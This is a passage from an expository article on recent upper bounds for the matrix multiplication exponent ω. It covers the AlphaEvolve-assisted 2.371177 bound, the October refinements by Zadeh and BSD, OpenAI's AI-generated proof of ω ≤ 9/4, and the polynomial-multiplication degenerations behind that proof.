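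The earlier example of border rank 2, x₁y₁z₂ + x₁y₂z₁ + x₂y₁z₁, has asymptotic rank 2 but asymptotic subrank 2^0.918. Its irreversibility is therefore about 1.089, so no algorithm that uses it as the intermediate tensor can prove a bound below about 2.177. For CW_q, Christandl and colleagues compute floors of 2.16 at q = 1, 2.21 at q = 5 and 2.23 at q = 6. These are lower than the floors of Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall because they cover methods that use any restriction, whereas the laser method only sets variables to zero and merges. They are all below 9/4, so the value of ω itself is now the stronger obstacle.

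The theorem applies to a fixed starting tensor. Christandl and colleagues point out that a sequence of tensors whose irreversibility tends to 1 would avoid its limit. For truncated polynomial multiplication, for example, the lowest bound the theorem allows falls towards 2 as the polynomials get longer. OpenAI's October 2026 proof also starts from polynomial multiplication, and irreversibility does not limit it.

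## How Google DeepMind and academic co-authors reached 2.371177

Dupont and colleagues searched for better numbers to put into the theorem behind the bound of 2.371339. They used the eighth power of the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor instead of the fourth, and did not change the laser method.

### A bound on ω as an optimization problem

Combination loss analysis leaves many frequencies open, such as how often each piece of the tensor occurs and how the numbers in its blocks split. Every choice of frequencies gives a valid bound Ω on ω, and the task is to make Ω as small as possible subject to

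E + M·Ω ≥ 2^(ℓ*−1) · log₂(q + 2).

ℓ* is the recursion level, and the starting tensor is the 2^(ℓ*−1)-th power of CW_q. Each CW_q takes q + 2 multiplications in the long run, so the right side is the logarithm of the number of multiplications for one copy of the starting tensor. E, the retained exponent, is the logarithm of the factor by which each copy increases the number of independent matrix products. M, the matrix size, is the logarithm of the factor by which each copy increases the shortest side of those matrices.

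The constraint requires E + M·Ω to be at least the cost. This reverses the logarithmic form of Schönhage's inequality, in which E + M·ω is at most the cost for the true exponent ω. Any Ω that satisfies the constraint is therefore at least as large as ω.

Zadeh's slightly better solution from October, with q = 5 and ℓ* = 4, has E ≈ 8.1061 and M ≈ 6.0530. Each copy of the eighth power multiplies the number of matrix products by about 2^E ≈ 276, the side of each product by about 2^M ≈ 66, and the number of scalar multiplications by 7⁸ = 5,764,801, whose base-2 logarithm is 8·log₂ 7 ≈ 22.4588. The smallest Ω that the constraint allows is therefore (22.4588 − 8.1061)/6.0530, or about 2.3712.

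A set of frequencies that meets all the constraints is a feasible point, and Alman and colleagues proved that every feasible point gives ω ≤ Ω. The problem is not convex, so a search that improves the bound at each step can end at a local minimum that isn't the global one. The bound is then weaker than it could have been, but still correct.

### The tree of parameters

The frequencies form a tree that follows the recursion. The eighth power of CW₅ has 153 pieces, one for each triple of non-negative integers adding up to 16. Dupont and colleagues call such a triple a shape. The root holds the frequency of each shape, and each shape has its own nodes below the root.

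A piece of the eighth power spans eight copies of CW₅, and cutting these into two halves of four also splits the piece's shape. The shape (6,5,5) can split in 30 ways, such as (3,2,3) in the first half and (3,3,2) in the second. The tree's node for (6,5,5) holds the frequency of each split, and the next level has nodes for the shapes of the halves.

Every step also has six versions, because the method of Alman and colleagues gives the three legs different roles, which can be assigned in six ways. They use all six, each on its own region of the tensor, and the region sizes are further parameters.

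A branch ends at any piece whose shape contains a zero, because that piece is a single matrix product. Its node holds a complete split distribution over strings of digits. The piece's contribution to M is the entropy of this distribution plus log₂ q times the average number of 1s in a string, with the sum weighted by how often the piece occurs. For T₀₂₂, the strings are 02, 11 and 20, and the best distribution gives log₂(q² + 2). This agrees with the earlier description of T₀₂₂ as the product ⟨1,1,q² + 2⟩.

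The other branches end at level 2, in nodes of shape (1,1,2), (1,2,1) or (2,1,1). Each of these nodes has one parameter μ, the frequency with which the 2 splits as 0 + 2. The split 2 + 0 also has frequency μ, and 1 + 1 has frequency 1 − 2μ.

Raising μ retains more products but makes them smaller. For q = 5, summed over the three legs, raising μ from 0 to 0.021 adds about 0.29 to the retained exponent and subtracts about 0.098 from the matrix size, which is equivalent to a loss of about 0.23 at an exponent of 2.3712. Beyond that point, raising μ loses more than it gains. The turning point is 1/(2 + q^ω), the frequency that the older analyses used for T₁₁₂. In the full problem, μ also affects how many products can share a block higher up in the tree, so its best value may differ.

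### How the retained exponent counts products

The retained exponent is a sum over the steps of the recursion. At each step, every leg limits the number of products that can survive, and only the tightest limit counts.

On the two legs with shared blocks, the limit is the number of available level-1 blocks divided by the number that one product needs. If a leg has 2¹⁰⁰ blocks and each product needs 2⁶⁰, there is room for 2⁴⁰ products. On the leg with unshared blocks, the limit is the entropy of the block frequencies minus a penalty for unwanted pieces.

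An example from the square of the tensor shows where the penalty comes from. Suppose we want the shapes (0,1,3), (1,3,0) and (3,0,1), each a third of the time. The numbers 0, 1 and 3 are then equally frequent on every leg. The shapes (0,3,1), (1,0,3) and (3,1,0) give the same frequencies, so setting blocks to zero according to their frequencies can't remove them. Of all the distributions with these leg frequencies, the one with the highest entropy uses all six shapes equally. The penalty is the difference between its entropy, log₂ 6, and the entropy of the distribution we want, log₂ 3, which is one bit.

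The maximum entropy in the penalty is the only quantity in the problem without an explicit formula, so it needs special treatment in both the search and the final proof.

### From 25,000 parameters to 7 million

Alman and colleagues solved the problem for ℓ* = 3, the fourth power, with the solver SNOPT, which repeatedly replaces the problem with a simpler one with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. They had no doubt the eighth power would give a better bound but considered it infeasible for SNOPT. SNOPT crashed on one question about rectangular matrices, probably because numerical errors had accumulated.

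The size of the problem grows doubly exponentially with ℓ*. The rules above give 5,778 nodes below the root for ℓ* = 3 and 1,552,338 for ℓ* = 4. The longest strings grow from four digits to eight, so their number rises from 3⁴ = 81 to 3⁸ = 6,561. The total number of parameters rises from about 25,000 to nearly 7 million.

Dupont and colleagues replaced SNOPT with gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. This method computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the bound, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it. Basic gradient descent can't handle constraints, so they rewrote the problem to remove them.

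Most of the constraints require frequencies to be nonnegative and to add up to one. The new program assigns each frequency an unrestricted number z and computes the frequency as e^z divided by the sum of e^z over the same distribution. Any numbers then produce valid frequencies, so the search can start from random values of z.

The earlier optimization with SNOPT handled the maximum entropies by treating the unknown distributions as additional parameters with their own constraints. The new program computes these distributions with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which repeatedly rescales a distribution to match the required frequencies on each leg in turn until all of them fit. To compute how the result depends on the parameters, the program differentiates the equations that the final distribution satisfies, which is more stable than differentiating every rescaling step.

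The program uses JAX, a Python library that computes derivatives automatically and runs on graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU is fast when it performs the same operation on many numbers at once, but the nodes of the tree have different numbers and kinds of children. The older program processed them one by one. Dupont and colleagues added phantom nodes to make the tree regular, masked them so that they don't affect the result, and sorted the nodes into a few groups that the GPU can process together. The phantom nodes increase the number of parameters by up to a factor of three, but they allow the whole tree to fit into arrays with up to ten axes.

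### What AlphaEvolve added

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) as a system in which language models rewrite programs and automated evaluators test the results. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) that it starts with a few simple programs and gives some of the better ones to a language model, which writes modified versions. An evaluator, ordinary code supplied by the user, runs and scores each new program. The next round starts from the highest-scoring programs.

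Here AlphaEvolve revised the gradient-based optimizer and scored each version by the bound on ω that it reached. One run took about five hours on a single GPU. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed evaluations of at most 20 minutes on one processor, so it could not have handled runs this long.

AlphaEvolve changed the search program, which then adjusted the millions of parameters. It did not choose the frequencies itself or change the theorem. Georgiev and colleagues use the same arrangement for difficult constructions, because one call to a language model can start a long numerical search that takes much less compute than the call. They found that AlphaEvolve does best when a smooth score rewards small improvements and sometimes does poorly otherwise. The bound on ω suits it well because progress can be measured in the fifth or sixth decimal place.

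Dupont and colleagues got better results when each new optimizer started from the best solution its parent program had found instead of from random values. In experiments by Georgiev and colleagues, this approach often produced a chain of specialized programs. Broad searches tended to do well early, and programs that made fine adjustments replaced them near a good solution.

The redesigned optimization alone lowered the bound by about 0.97 × 10⁻⁴, to roughly 2.371242. Adding AlphaEvolve brought the total improvement to about 1.62 × 10⁻⁴ and the bound to 2.371177. AlphaEvolve therefore accounts for about 0.65 × 10⁻⁴, or about 40 percent, of the total improvement.

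That 40 percent reflects both the rewritten code and the computing time of all the earlier programs in the chain, because each program continued from its parent's solution. Dupont and colleagues don't report how far the original optimizer would have got with the same additional time, and they don't describe the changes that AlphaEvolve made to the code. The first 0.97 × 10⁻⁴ also combines the effects of the new optimizer and the move to the eighth power.

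### From a numerical solution to a proof

The optimizer works with floating-point numbers, which have rounding errors, so its output is not yet a proof. Dupont and colleagues rounded the solution to fractions and recomputed every quantity in exact arithmetic. Logarithms are usually irrational, so the team replaced each one with a fraction slightly above or below it, whichever made the constraint harder to satisfy. If the constraint holds with these fractions, it also holds with the true values.

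The maximum entropies need an upper bound, because overestimating them only increases the penalty and lowers E. Let p be a distribution that has the required frequencies on all three legs and gives every allowed shape a positive probability. If p had the maximum entropy, the logarithm of each probability would be a constant plus one term for each of the three numbers in the shape. Dupont and colleagues prove that if log₂ p is within ε of this form for every shape, the maximum entropy is at most H(p) + 2ε.

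Because entropy is concave, the entropy of any other distribution r with the same leg frequencies is at most H(p) plus the sum of −log₂ p(s)·(r(s) − p(s)) over all shapes s. The part of log₂ p that has the exact form cancels in this sum, because its average depends only on the leg frequencies, which p and r share. The rest of log₂ p is at most ε in absolute value, and the absolute differences between two distributions add up to at most 2, so the sum is at most 2ε.

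After this step, the bound rests on the theorem of Alman and colleagues and on the exact calculation, regardless of how the optimizer found the solution or whether AlphaEvolve's code contained errors. The August paper announced a repository for the solution and the checking code but did not yet provide it.

### Human and machine contributions

People proved the theorem. Josh Alman, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Renfei Zhou, who worked on the 2.371177 bound, were among the six authors who held the previous record of 2.371339. Zhou also co-wrote all three record papers of 2022 to 2024. The project grew out of conversations at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in the fall of 2025.

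Seven of the ten authors are listed as equal contributors: Zhou and the Google DeepMind researchers Emilien Dupont, Marvin Eisenberger, Borislav Kozlovskii, Abbas Mehrabian, Francisco Ruiz and Abigail See. The team reformulated the problem and designed the gradient method, AlphaEvolve revised the resulting program, and numerical optimization found the frequencies.

Dupont and colleagues described their improvement as comparable in size to most of those since Coppersmith and Winograd's bound of 1990. The two records before theirs lowered the bound by about 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.1 × 10⁻⁴. They expected the same approach could bring further modest gains, but thought larger ones would probably require new mathematical ideas.

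### Two refinements in October

On 5 October 2026, within two months of the August bound, a developer using the name BSD released *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with a MacBook and a proof assistant*. The release includes software and a certificate for ω < 2.371169353, which is about 0.000008 below the August bound.

Reza Zadeh of the company Matroid lowered the bound to 2.37115924 the next day, about 0.000018 below the August value. He also used the eighth power of CW₅, but with 212,820 parameters, about 1/33 as many as the August search.

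He did this by making many parameters equal. Six copies of the construction, with the legs in different orders, share one tree, which also makes the three sides of the resulting matrices equal. Within the tree, nodes at level 3 with the same parent and the same shape share their parameters across the six regions. Strings that differ only by swapping halves, at any level, have the same probability, so 0012, 0021, 1200 and 2100 need one parameter instead of four. The program stores 43,248 nodes instead of about 1.55 million. These restrictions exclude some solutions, but at least one of the remaining solutions is better than the August solution.

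Many nodes occur so rarely that changing their parameters hardly affects the bound, so ordinary gradient steps barely move those parameters. Zadeh's optimizer therefore rescales each parameter by roughly one over the square root of its weight, which gives a parameter with weight 10⁻⁸ a factor of 10,000. It then searches with a quasi-Newton method, which estimates the curvature of the problem from its previous steps.

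The second difficulty is that only the lowest of the three limits counts, so a search can raise their average without improving the result. Zadeh adds six controls, two each for the root, level 4 and level 3, that shift frequencies to rebalance the limits. His last series of runs used 10,087 evaluations and lowered the bound from about 2.3711611 to 2.3711592. He did not test the parts of the method separately, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

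His certificate also treats the maximum entropies differently. Dupont and colleagues need a distribution with exactly the right frequencies on each leg. Zadeh assigns a positive factor to each number on each leg and multiplies the three factors of a shape s to get a weight t(s). If α is the distribution in use, then for any choice of factors the maximum entropy is at most

log₂ Σ t(s) − Σ α(s) log₂ t(s),

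where both sums run over all allowed shapes. In the earlier example from the square, setting every factor to 1 gives log₂ 15, or about 3.91, because the square has 15 shapes. Shrinking the factors for the numbers 2 and 4 towards zero brings the bound down to log₂ 6, or about 2.58, which is the true maximum. Poorly chosen factors weaken the bound on ω but can't invalidate it.

Zadeh published the full solution with a checker that needs only Python's standard library and doesn't use the optimizer's code. The checker rebuilds the distributions from fractions of whole numbers and bounds each logarithm above and below by fractions. At Ω = 2.37115924, the left side of the constraint exceeds the right side by about 8.5 × 10⁻⁹. The logarithms are accurate to more than 20 decimal places, so their error is far smaller than this margin. The checker covers the arithmetic but not the theorem of Alman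 and colleagues, which Zadeh did not formalize in a proof assistant.

Zadeh used generative AI tools for the numerical exploration, the software and the manuscript, and credits computational notes by Eric Naslund for parts of the approach.

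## OpenAI's October theorem compared with the earlier bounds

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an AI model had produced. One of them, *An Upper Bound of 9/4 for the Matrix Multiplication Exponent*, proves that ω ≤ 9/4 over the complex numbers. On the same day, Zadeh lowered the laser-method bound to 2.37115924. OpenAI's proof starts from polynomial multiplication instead of the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor.

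### The theorem and its September predecessor

For every positive ε, the theorem guarantees an algorithm that needs at most a constant times n^(9/4+ε) operations, but it does not guarantee one for ε = 0.

The theorem also covers real matrices, because an algorithm can store each complex number as two real numbers. A complex multiplication then takes four real multiplications, one addition and one subtraction, so the number of operations grows only by a constant factor. This doesn't work for the integers modulo a prime, because the complex numbers don't contain those fields. Other researchers extended the theorem to them later in October.

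OpenAI first proved a weaker version of the theorem in the manuscript *Complex Matrix Multiplication Below 2.258 and Rectangular Bounds*, dated 24 September ("complex" refers to the complex numbers). Huanyi Zhou (2026) writes in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* that this manuscript also belongs to the polynomial approach.

Amanov and colleagues report that the September manuscript proved that the exponent for multiplying an n-by-n^κ matrix by an n^κ-by-n matrix is exactly 2 for κ up to 0.465. The laser method had reached κ = 0.321334. For n = 1,000,000, this raises the limit on the inner dimension n^κ from about 85 to about 617. The increase in κ is about 19 times the previous one.

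### When the proofs came out

Maier says OpenAI released the 9/4 manuscript on 2 October, while Amanov and colleagues say it released the manuscript together with a Lean proof on 6 October.

The earlier date comes from the manuscript itself. OpenAI's identifiers for the two manuscripts end in "September-24-2026" and "October-2-2026", and Amanov and colleagues cite both as preprints of the "OpenAI Math Release". OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the release, is dated 6 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) gives the same publication date for the whole collection. On 7 October, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the website of the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, listed "Matrix multiplication with exponent at most 9/4" as family 107.

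OpenAI's manuscript on the 2.258 bound is dated 24 September, and its manuscript on the 2.25 bound is dated eight days later, 2 October. OpenAI published both on 6 October, so outside readers got the two results at once.

### What OpenAI says about the model

In its announcement, OpenAI attributed the results to "an internal frontier model", which it didn't name. It had not released the model and said it was working to do so responsibly.

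TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and organized the results into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to roughly one problem, about one problem in eleven led to a published result. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot. That average covers only the selected results, so it leaves out the computing used on failed attempts, and the 9/4 proof may have taken far more or far less. OpenAI also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning.

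OpenAI calls the collection "raw research data", according to Maier. The repository's introduction warns that "some of the unformalized results", those without a Lean proof, "could have issues". Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three unformalized manuscripts in algebraic geometry because of a sign error. *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says that by 24 November the collection had grown to 730 manuscripts and OpenAI had formalized about 42 percent of the main results. The 9/4 theorem had a Lean proof from the start, so the errors elsewhere in the collection are no reason to doubt it.

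In October the model found a new way to bound ω, whereas people had developed the theorem behind the August bound.

### The size of the step

From 2.371177 to 9/4 the bound fell by 0.121177. The last three steps within the laser method before October were 0.000314, 0.000213 and 0.000162.

The table compares the main bounds since 1990 by their powers of n at n = 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors.

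| Bound on ω | Authors | Drop from the row above | n^bound for n = 1,000,000, in trillions | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.375477 | Coppersmith and Winograd | – | 179.0 | – |
| 2.37369 | Stothers | 0.001787 | 174.6 | 2.4% |
| 2.3728639 | Le Gall | 0.000826 | 172.7 | 1.1% |
| 2.3728596 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | 0.000004 | 172.6 | 0.006% |
| 2.371866 | Duan and colleagues | 0.000994 | 170.3 | 1.4% |
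| 2.371552 | Vassilevska Williams and colleagues | 0.000314 | 169.6 | 0.4% |
| 2.371339 | Alman and colleagues | 0.000213 | 169.1 | 0.3% |
| 2.371177 | Dupont and colleagues | 0.000162 | 168.7 | 0.2% |
| 2.258 | OpenAI, September manuscript | 0.113177 | 35.3 | 79% |
| 2.25 | OpenAI, October manuscript | 0.008 | 31.6 | 10% |

When n is one million, n^2.371177 is about 0.2 percent smaller than n^2.371339, and n^2.25 is smaller than n^2.371177 by a factor of about 5.3. The schoolbook exponent of 3 gives a million trillion.

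The ratio of n^2.371177 to n^2.25 grows with n, from about 2.3 at n = 1,000 to about 12 at n = 1,000,000,000. For the August improvement, the corresponding ratio reaches 2 only when n has about 1,859 digits.

Work from 1990 to August 2026 lowered the bound by 0.0043. OpenAI's two manuscripts together lowered it about 28 times as far, and about 93 percent of that drop came with the September manuscript. Their combined drop was slightly larger than Coppersmith and Winograd's famous improvement, which lowered the record by a little over 0.10 from the 2.48 that Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) gives for Strassen's first laser-method bound, from 1986.

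The 1990 bound was about 0.1255 above the true value, which is now known. Thirty-six years later, the August bound was still 0.1212 above it, so work on the laser method in between had removed about 3 percent of the excess.

### Which record the theorem broke

Amanov and colleagues give 2.371339 as the previous upper bound, while Huanyi Zhou gives 2.371177. Both bounds are correct. The first appeared in the proceedings of a 2025 conference, and the second in a preprint that was two months old when Amanov and colleagues finished their paper. They don't cite the preprint or explain why they used 2.371339. They may have missed the preprint or preferred the published bound.

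Going by date, 2.371177 is the better bound to compare with 9/4, because it was the lowest from outside OpenAI on 2 October, the date on the 9/4 manuscript. By the day of publication, BSD and Zadeh had produced slightly lower bounds. OpenAI also already had a bound of 2.258, but in a manuscript that nobody outside the company had seen.

The choice of earlier bound makes almost no difference to the size of the improvement, which is 0.121339 measured from 2.371339 and 0.121159 measured from Zadeh's bound.

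### A numerical optimum and a closed form

The digits of 2.371177 depend only on where a search through millions of frequencies stopped, and no formula is known for the limit of such searches.

The number 9/4 comes out of a formula. Amanov and colleagues condense their version of the proof into one comparison for polynomials with a coefficients each. In the long run, (2a − 1)¹⁸ multiplications are enough for a product of matrices with side a⁸. ("In the long run" means that the comparison holds for large powers of both sides, up to a factor that doesn't affect the exponent.) Taking logarithms gives

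ω ≤ 18·log(2a − 1) / (8·log a) = (9/4) · log(2a − 1) / log a.

The last fraction is always above 1 for a ≥ 2, but it approaches 1 as a grows, because doubling a number adds only a fixed amount to its logarithm. The bounds therefore approach 18/8, or 9/4, from above without reaching it, so the theorem uses ≤. The older records use < because their laser-method figures are rounded up from slightly better solutions.

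A person can follow every step of the 9/4 proof without a computer, although finding the comparison was the hard part. The proof has no frequencies left to tune, so improving on 9/4 would have needed a new ingredient, whereas BSD and Zadeh could improve on 2.371177 with the existing theorem and a better search.

### Why the exponents don't predict running time

The table above leaves out the constant factor, which can matter more than the exponent in practice. *Improved bound for complexity of matrix multiplication* shows that applying a scheme for m-by-m matrices repeatedly to blocks introduces a constant that depends on m, partly because of the additions the scheme needs. Schemes with better exponents tend to have a much larger m, and so a much larger constant.

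With a = 1,000, the formula for 9/4 yields only ω ≤ 2.476, which is worse than the 1990 bound. It first beats 2.371177 when a is about 390,000, and the matrices of side a⁸ then have about 10⁴⁵ rows. To get below 2.258, a must have 85 digits. Other arrangements of the same ingredients do better for short polynomials, so these figures don't show how large the matrices must be for every algorithm of this kind. But the formula approaches 9/4 only as the constructions grow, and large powers of each construction must then be taken.

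The ε in the theorem has a similar effect. At n = 1,000,000, an ε of 0.01 makes n^(9/4+ε) about 15 percent larger than n^(9/4). That is far more than the 0.2 percent reduction from lowering the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177, and more than the reduction from lowering it from 2.258 to 2.25.

Suppose one algorithm takes n^2.807 operations, as Strassen's does up to a constant, and another takes 1,000·n^2.25. The second uses fewer operations only once n exceeds about 240,000. If its constant were a million, n would have to exceed about 58 billion. Nobody has published a constant for OpenAI's algorithm that would allow a real comparison. Shpilka (2026) gave an explicit version three weeks after the release, in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, but an explicit algorithm can still be too slow at every size anyone uses.

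An operation count is also a poor measure of time on a real machine. It counts every addition and multiplication equally and ignores the time spent moving numbers between memory and processor. It also ignores how many operations a chip can carry out at once and the rounding errors that build up when a program adds and subtracts large intermediate results. The October theorem therefore does not make graphics processors run any faster. Renfei Zhou, a researcher in the field, told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that the aim was to see how close to 2 the exponent could come "in theory".

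## How polynomial multiplication yields the exponent 9/4

OpenAI's October proof derives fast matrix multiplication from the fact that two polynomials can be multiplied using few multiplications. The version by Amanov and colleagues uses five facts about polynomial multiplication and a theorem that Strassen published in 1988.

### Why polynomials are cheap

For whole numbers a and b, the polynomial multiplication tensor is

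P(a,b) = Σ xᵢyⱼzᵢ₊ⱼ₋₁, with i from 1 to a and j from 1 to b.

P(a,b) encodes the product of a polynomial f with a coefficients and a polynomial g with b coefficients. The x's stand for the coefficients of f, the y's stand for those of g, and the z's mark the coefficients of fg. For example, P(2,2) is x₁y₁z₁ + (x₁y₂ + x₂y₁)z₂ + x₂y₂z₃.

Multiplying f and g term by term takes ab multiplications, but interpolation takes only a + b − 1. The product fg has a + b − 1 coefficients, so its values at a + b − 1 different points determine it. Each of these values takes one multiplication, of the value of f by the value of g at that point. Computing the values of f and g and recovering the coefficients of fg are linear steps, which don't count towards the rank.

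Let f = f₀ + f₁t and g = g₀ + g₁t. Interpolation finds fg using three multiplications, which are f₀g₀ (the value of fg at 0), (f₀ + f₁)(g₀ + g₁) (the value at 1) and f₁g₁ (the leading coefficient, or "value at infinity"). The middle coefficient of fg is the second product minus the other two. For polynomials with 100 coefficients each, interpolation uses 199 multiplications instead of 10,000.

If a field is too small to have enough points, Amanov and colleagues use expressions in a formal variable as points. This shows that the border rank of P(a,b) is at most a + b − 1 over every field, which is enough to bound ω.

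### Pieces that share a polynomial

Some polynomial products are already matrix products. A polynomial with one coefficient is a number, so P(1,b) multiplies a number by a list of b numbers, which is the matrix product ⟨1,1,b⟩. Likewise, P(a,1) is ⟨a,1,1⟩. Swapping the second and third legs of P(a,1) gives an inner product of length a, which is ⟨1,a,1⟩. The proof breaks large polynomial products into pieces of this kind.

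The pieces all use the same polynomial f, so they form a partial direct sum with a shared first leg, written S ⊕₁ T for two tensors S and T. Multiplying f by k different polynomials, each with b coefficients, is a partial direct sum of k copies of P(a,b), which equals P(a,b) ⊗ ⟨1,1,k⟩. An arrow S → T means that T is a degeneration of S.

The volume of a matrix product ⟨k,l,m⟩ is klm, the number of multiplications in the schoolbook method. As shown earlier, if r multiplications are enough for a product of volume V, whatever its shape, then V^(ω/3) ≤ r.

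### Separating computations that share an input

A partial direct sum may contain several copies of the same computation. If they all use the shared input in the same way, they combine into one larger computation, as in P(a,b) ⊗ ⟨1,1,k⟩, but they often use it in different ways.

An example is the tensor from which Strassen derived his first laser-method bound in 1986. It takes a list of q numbers, multiplies the list by a number, and also forms its inner product with a second list:

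Σᵢ (xᵢy₀zᵢ + xᵢyᵢz₀) = ⟨q,1,1⟩ ⊕₁ ⟨1,q,1⟩.

Nesting this tensor in itself turns the shared list into a q-by-q matrix X. Two of the four resulting summands are the matrix–vector products Xu and Xᵀw, where Xᵀ is the transpose of X, meaning X with its rows and columns exchanged. If they were Xu and Xw, they would together be the product of X with a two-column matrix, but the transpose prevents this. Coppersmith and Winograd described this obstacle in 1990, as Li (2026) points out in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*.

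The separation step overcomes it by giving each computation its own copy of the shared input. Suppose a routine takes X, u and w and returns Xu and Xᵀw. Choose two unrelated matrices X₁ and X₂ and set

- X(t) = X₁ + εX₂t
- u(t) = u₁ + u₂t
- w(t) = w₁ + ε²w₂t

Three runs of the routine give all the coefficients of X(t)u(t) and X(t)ᵀw(t) by interpolation. In the first product, the constant term is X₁u₁ and the coefficient of t is X₁u₂ + εX₂u₁. In the second, the coefficient of t is εX₂ᵀw₁ + ε²X₁ᵀw₂ and the coefficient of t² is ε³X₂ᵀw₂. We divide the last two coefficients by ε and ε³ and let ε go to zero, which leaves X₁u₁, X₁u₂, X₂ᵀw₁ and X₂ᵀw₂. X₂ now appears only as its transpose, so we can remove the transpose by renaming the entries. The three runs therefore compute two independent products, each of a q-by-q matrix and a two-column matrix.

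The general rule for m computations T₁ to Tₘ with a shared first leg is

(T₁ ⊕₁ … ⊕₁ Tₘ) ⊗ P(m,t) → (T₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Tₘ) ⊗ P(1,t).

The factor P(m,t) supplies m copies of the shared input and t copies of the other inputs. Copy i of the first and copy j of the second meet in output k = i + j − 1. We want computation number ℓ to keep only copy i = ℓ of the shared input. To achieve this, multiply

- copy i of the shared input by ε^(i²)
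- copy j of the other input of computation ℓ by ε^(ℓ² + 2ℓ(j−1))
- output k of computation ℓ by ε^(−2ℓk)

The exponents add up to (i − ℓ)², which is zero when i = ℓ and positive otherwise. The factor on the shared input depends only on i, as it must, because all the computations use that input.

Suppose a bundle consists of h copies of a computation S that are the same up to relabeling. With m = t = h, the factor P(h,h) takes 2h − 1 multiplications. So 2h − 1 copies of the bundle yield h independent copies of S ⊗ ⟨1,1,h⟩, which is fewer than two bundles per copy. This factor of two doesn't grow with the size of the bundle, so it disappears in the limit of large powers.

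This gives a counterpart to Schönhage's inequality. If a partial direct sum of matrix products with volumes V₁, V₂ and so on has border rank at most r, then

(V₁ + V₂ + …)^(ω/3) ≤ r.

For two products, we take the N-th power and keep the summands that use the first product m times and the second N − m times. There are h = N!/(m!(N−m)!) such summands, all the same up to relabeling. Separation turns them into matrix products of volume h·V₁^m·V₂^(N−m). By the binomial theorem, these volumes add up to (V₁ + V₂)^N over the N + 1 values of m, so the best m gives at least (V₁ + V₂)^N/(N + 1). After we take the N-th root, the effect of the factor N + 1 disappears as N grows.

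Strassen's tensor shows how strong this inequality is. Its border rank is at most q + 1, because

Σᵢ xᵢ(y₀ + εyᵢ)(z₀ + εzᵢ) − (Σᵢ xᵢ)y₀z₀

is ε times the tensor plus a term with ε². The two matrix products in it have volume q each, so (2q)^(ω/3) ≤ q + 1. For q = 3 this is 6^(ω/3) ≤ 4, which gives ω < 2.3212. A tensor that researchers had known for forty years therefore already yields a bound well below 2.371177.

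### Trading coefficients

The remaining two reductions apply only to polynomials. The first is the concavity degeneration, which holds for b ≥ 2:

P(a,b) ⊕₁ P(a,b) → P(a,b+1) ⊕₁ P(a,b−1).

In terms of polynomials, two multiplications of f by polynomials with b coefficients can be traded for one by a polynomial r with b + 1 coefficients and one by a polynomial p with b − 1 coefficients. Write r = r′ + ct^b, where r′ has b coefficients and c is the leading coefficient of r. Then multiply f by

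g = r′ − tp/ε and h = ct^(b−1) + p/ε,

which both have b coefficients. In the sum fg + t·fh, the terms with p cancel, leaving exactly fr. And ε·fh equals fp plus a term that vanishes with ε.

As a check, let f = 1 + 2t, r = 3 + 4t + 5t², p = 7 and ε = 0.001. Then g = 3 − 6996t and h = 7000 + 5t. The products are fg = 3 − 6990t − 13992t² and fh = 7000 + 14005t + 10t². Adding fg and t·fh gives 3 + 10t + 13t² + 10t³, which is fr. Multiplying fh by 0.001 gives 7 + 14.005t + 0.01t², which is close to fp = 7 + 14t.

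### Three products from one

The tripling degeneration goes from one long polynomial to three short ones. Write P′(a,b) for P(a,b) with its second and third legs swapped. Then

P(a,3b+a−1) → P(a,b) ⊕₁ P′(a,b) ⊕₁ P(a,b).

The smallest case, a = 2 and b = 1, shows how it works. Multiplying f₀ + f₁t by g₀ + g₁t + g₂t² + g₃t³ gives the coefficients

- f₀g₀
- f₁g₀ + f₀g₁
- f₁g₁ + f₀g₂
- f₀g₃ + f₁g₂
- f₁g₃

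If g₁ and g₂ were zero, the first two coefficients would be f times g₀, the last two would be f times g₃, and the middle one would be unused. Setting g₁ = εu and g₂ = εv makes use of the middle coefficient. Divided by ε, it equals f₁u + f₀v, an inner product of f with two new numbers. This also adds terms to the second and fourth coefficients, but those terms have a factor of ε and vanish as ε goes to zero.

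The general case works the same way. Multiplying f by the lowest b coefficients of the long polynomial g gives one product, and multiplying f by the highest b coefficients gives another. This leaves b output coefficients free and a + b − 1 coefficients in the middle of g. Each free output is a weighted sum of consecutive middle coefficients, with the a coefficients of f as weights. If we number the middle coefficients and the free outputs from the top down, this computation is P′(a,b). The lowest and highest coefficients of g don't contribute to the free outputs, so the only unwanted terms are those that the middle coefficients add to the first two products. Multiplying the middle coefficients by ε removes these terms.

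Without the middle product, two products with f need a polynomial g with 2b + a − 1 coefficients, so another b coefficients give a third product.

Neither reduction changes f. We can therefore apply them to some pieces of a partial direct sum and leave the others as they are.

### A worked example with a = 2

Amanov and colleagues illustrate the method with polynomials f that have two coefficients. They start with four copies of P(2,2) that share f.

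| Pieces, all sharing f | Reduction used |
|---|---|
| P(2,2), P(2,2), P(2,2), P(2,2) | – |
| P(2,1), P(2,3), P(2,3), P(2,1) | concavity with b = 2, twice |
| P(2,1), P(2,2), P(2,4), P(2,1) | concavity with b = 3, on the two middle pieces |
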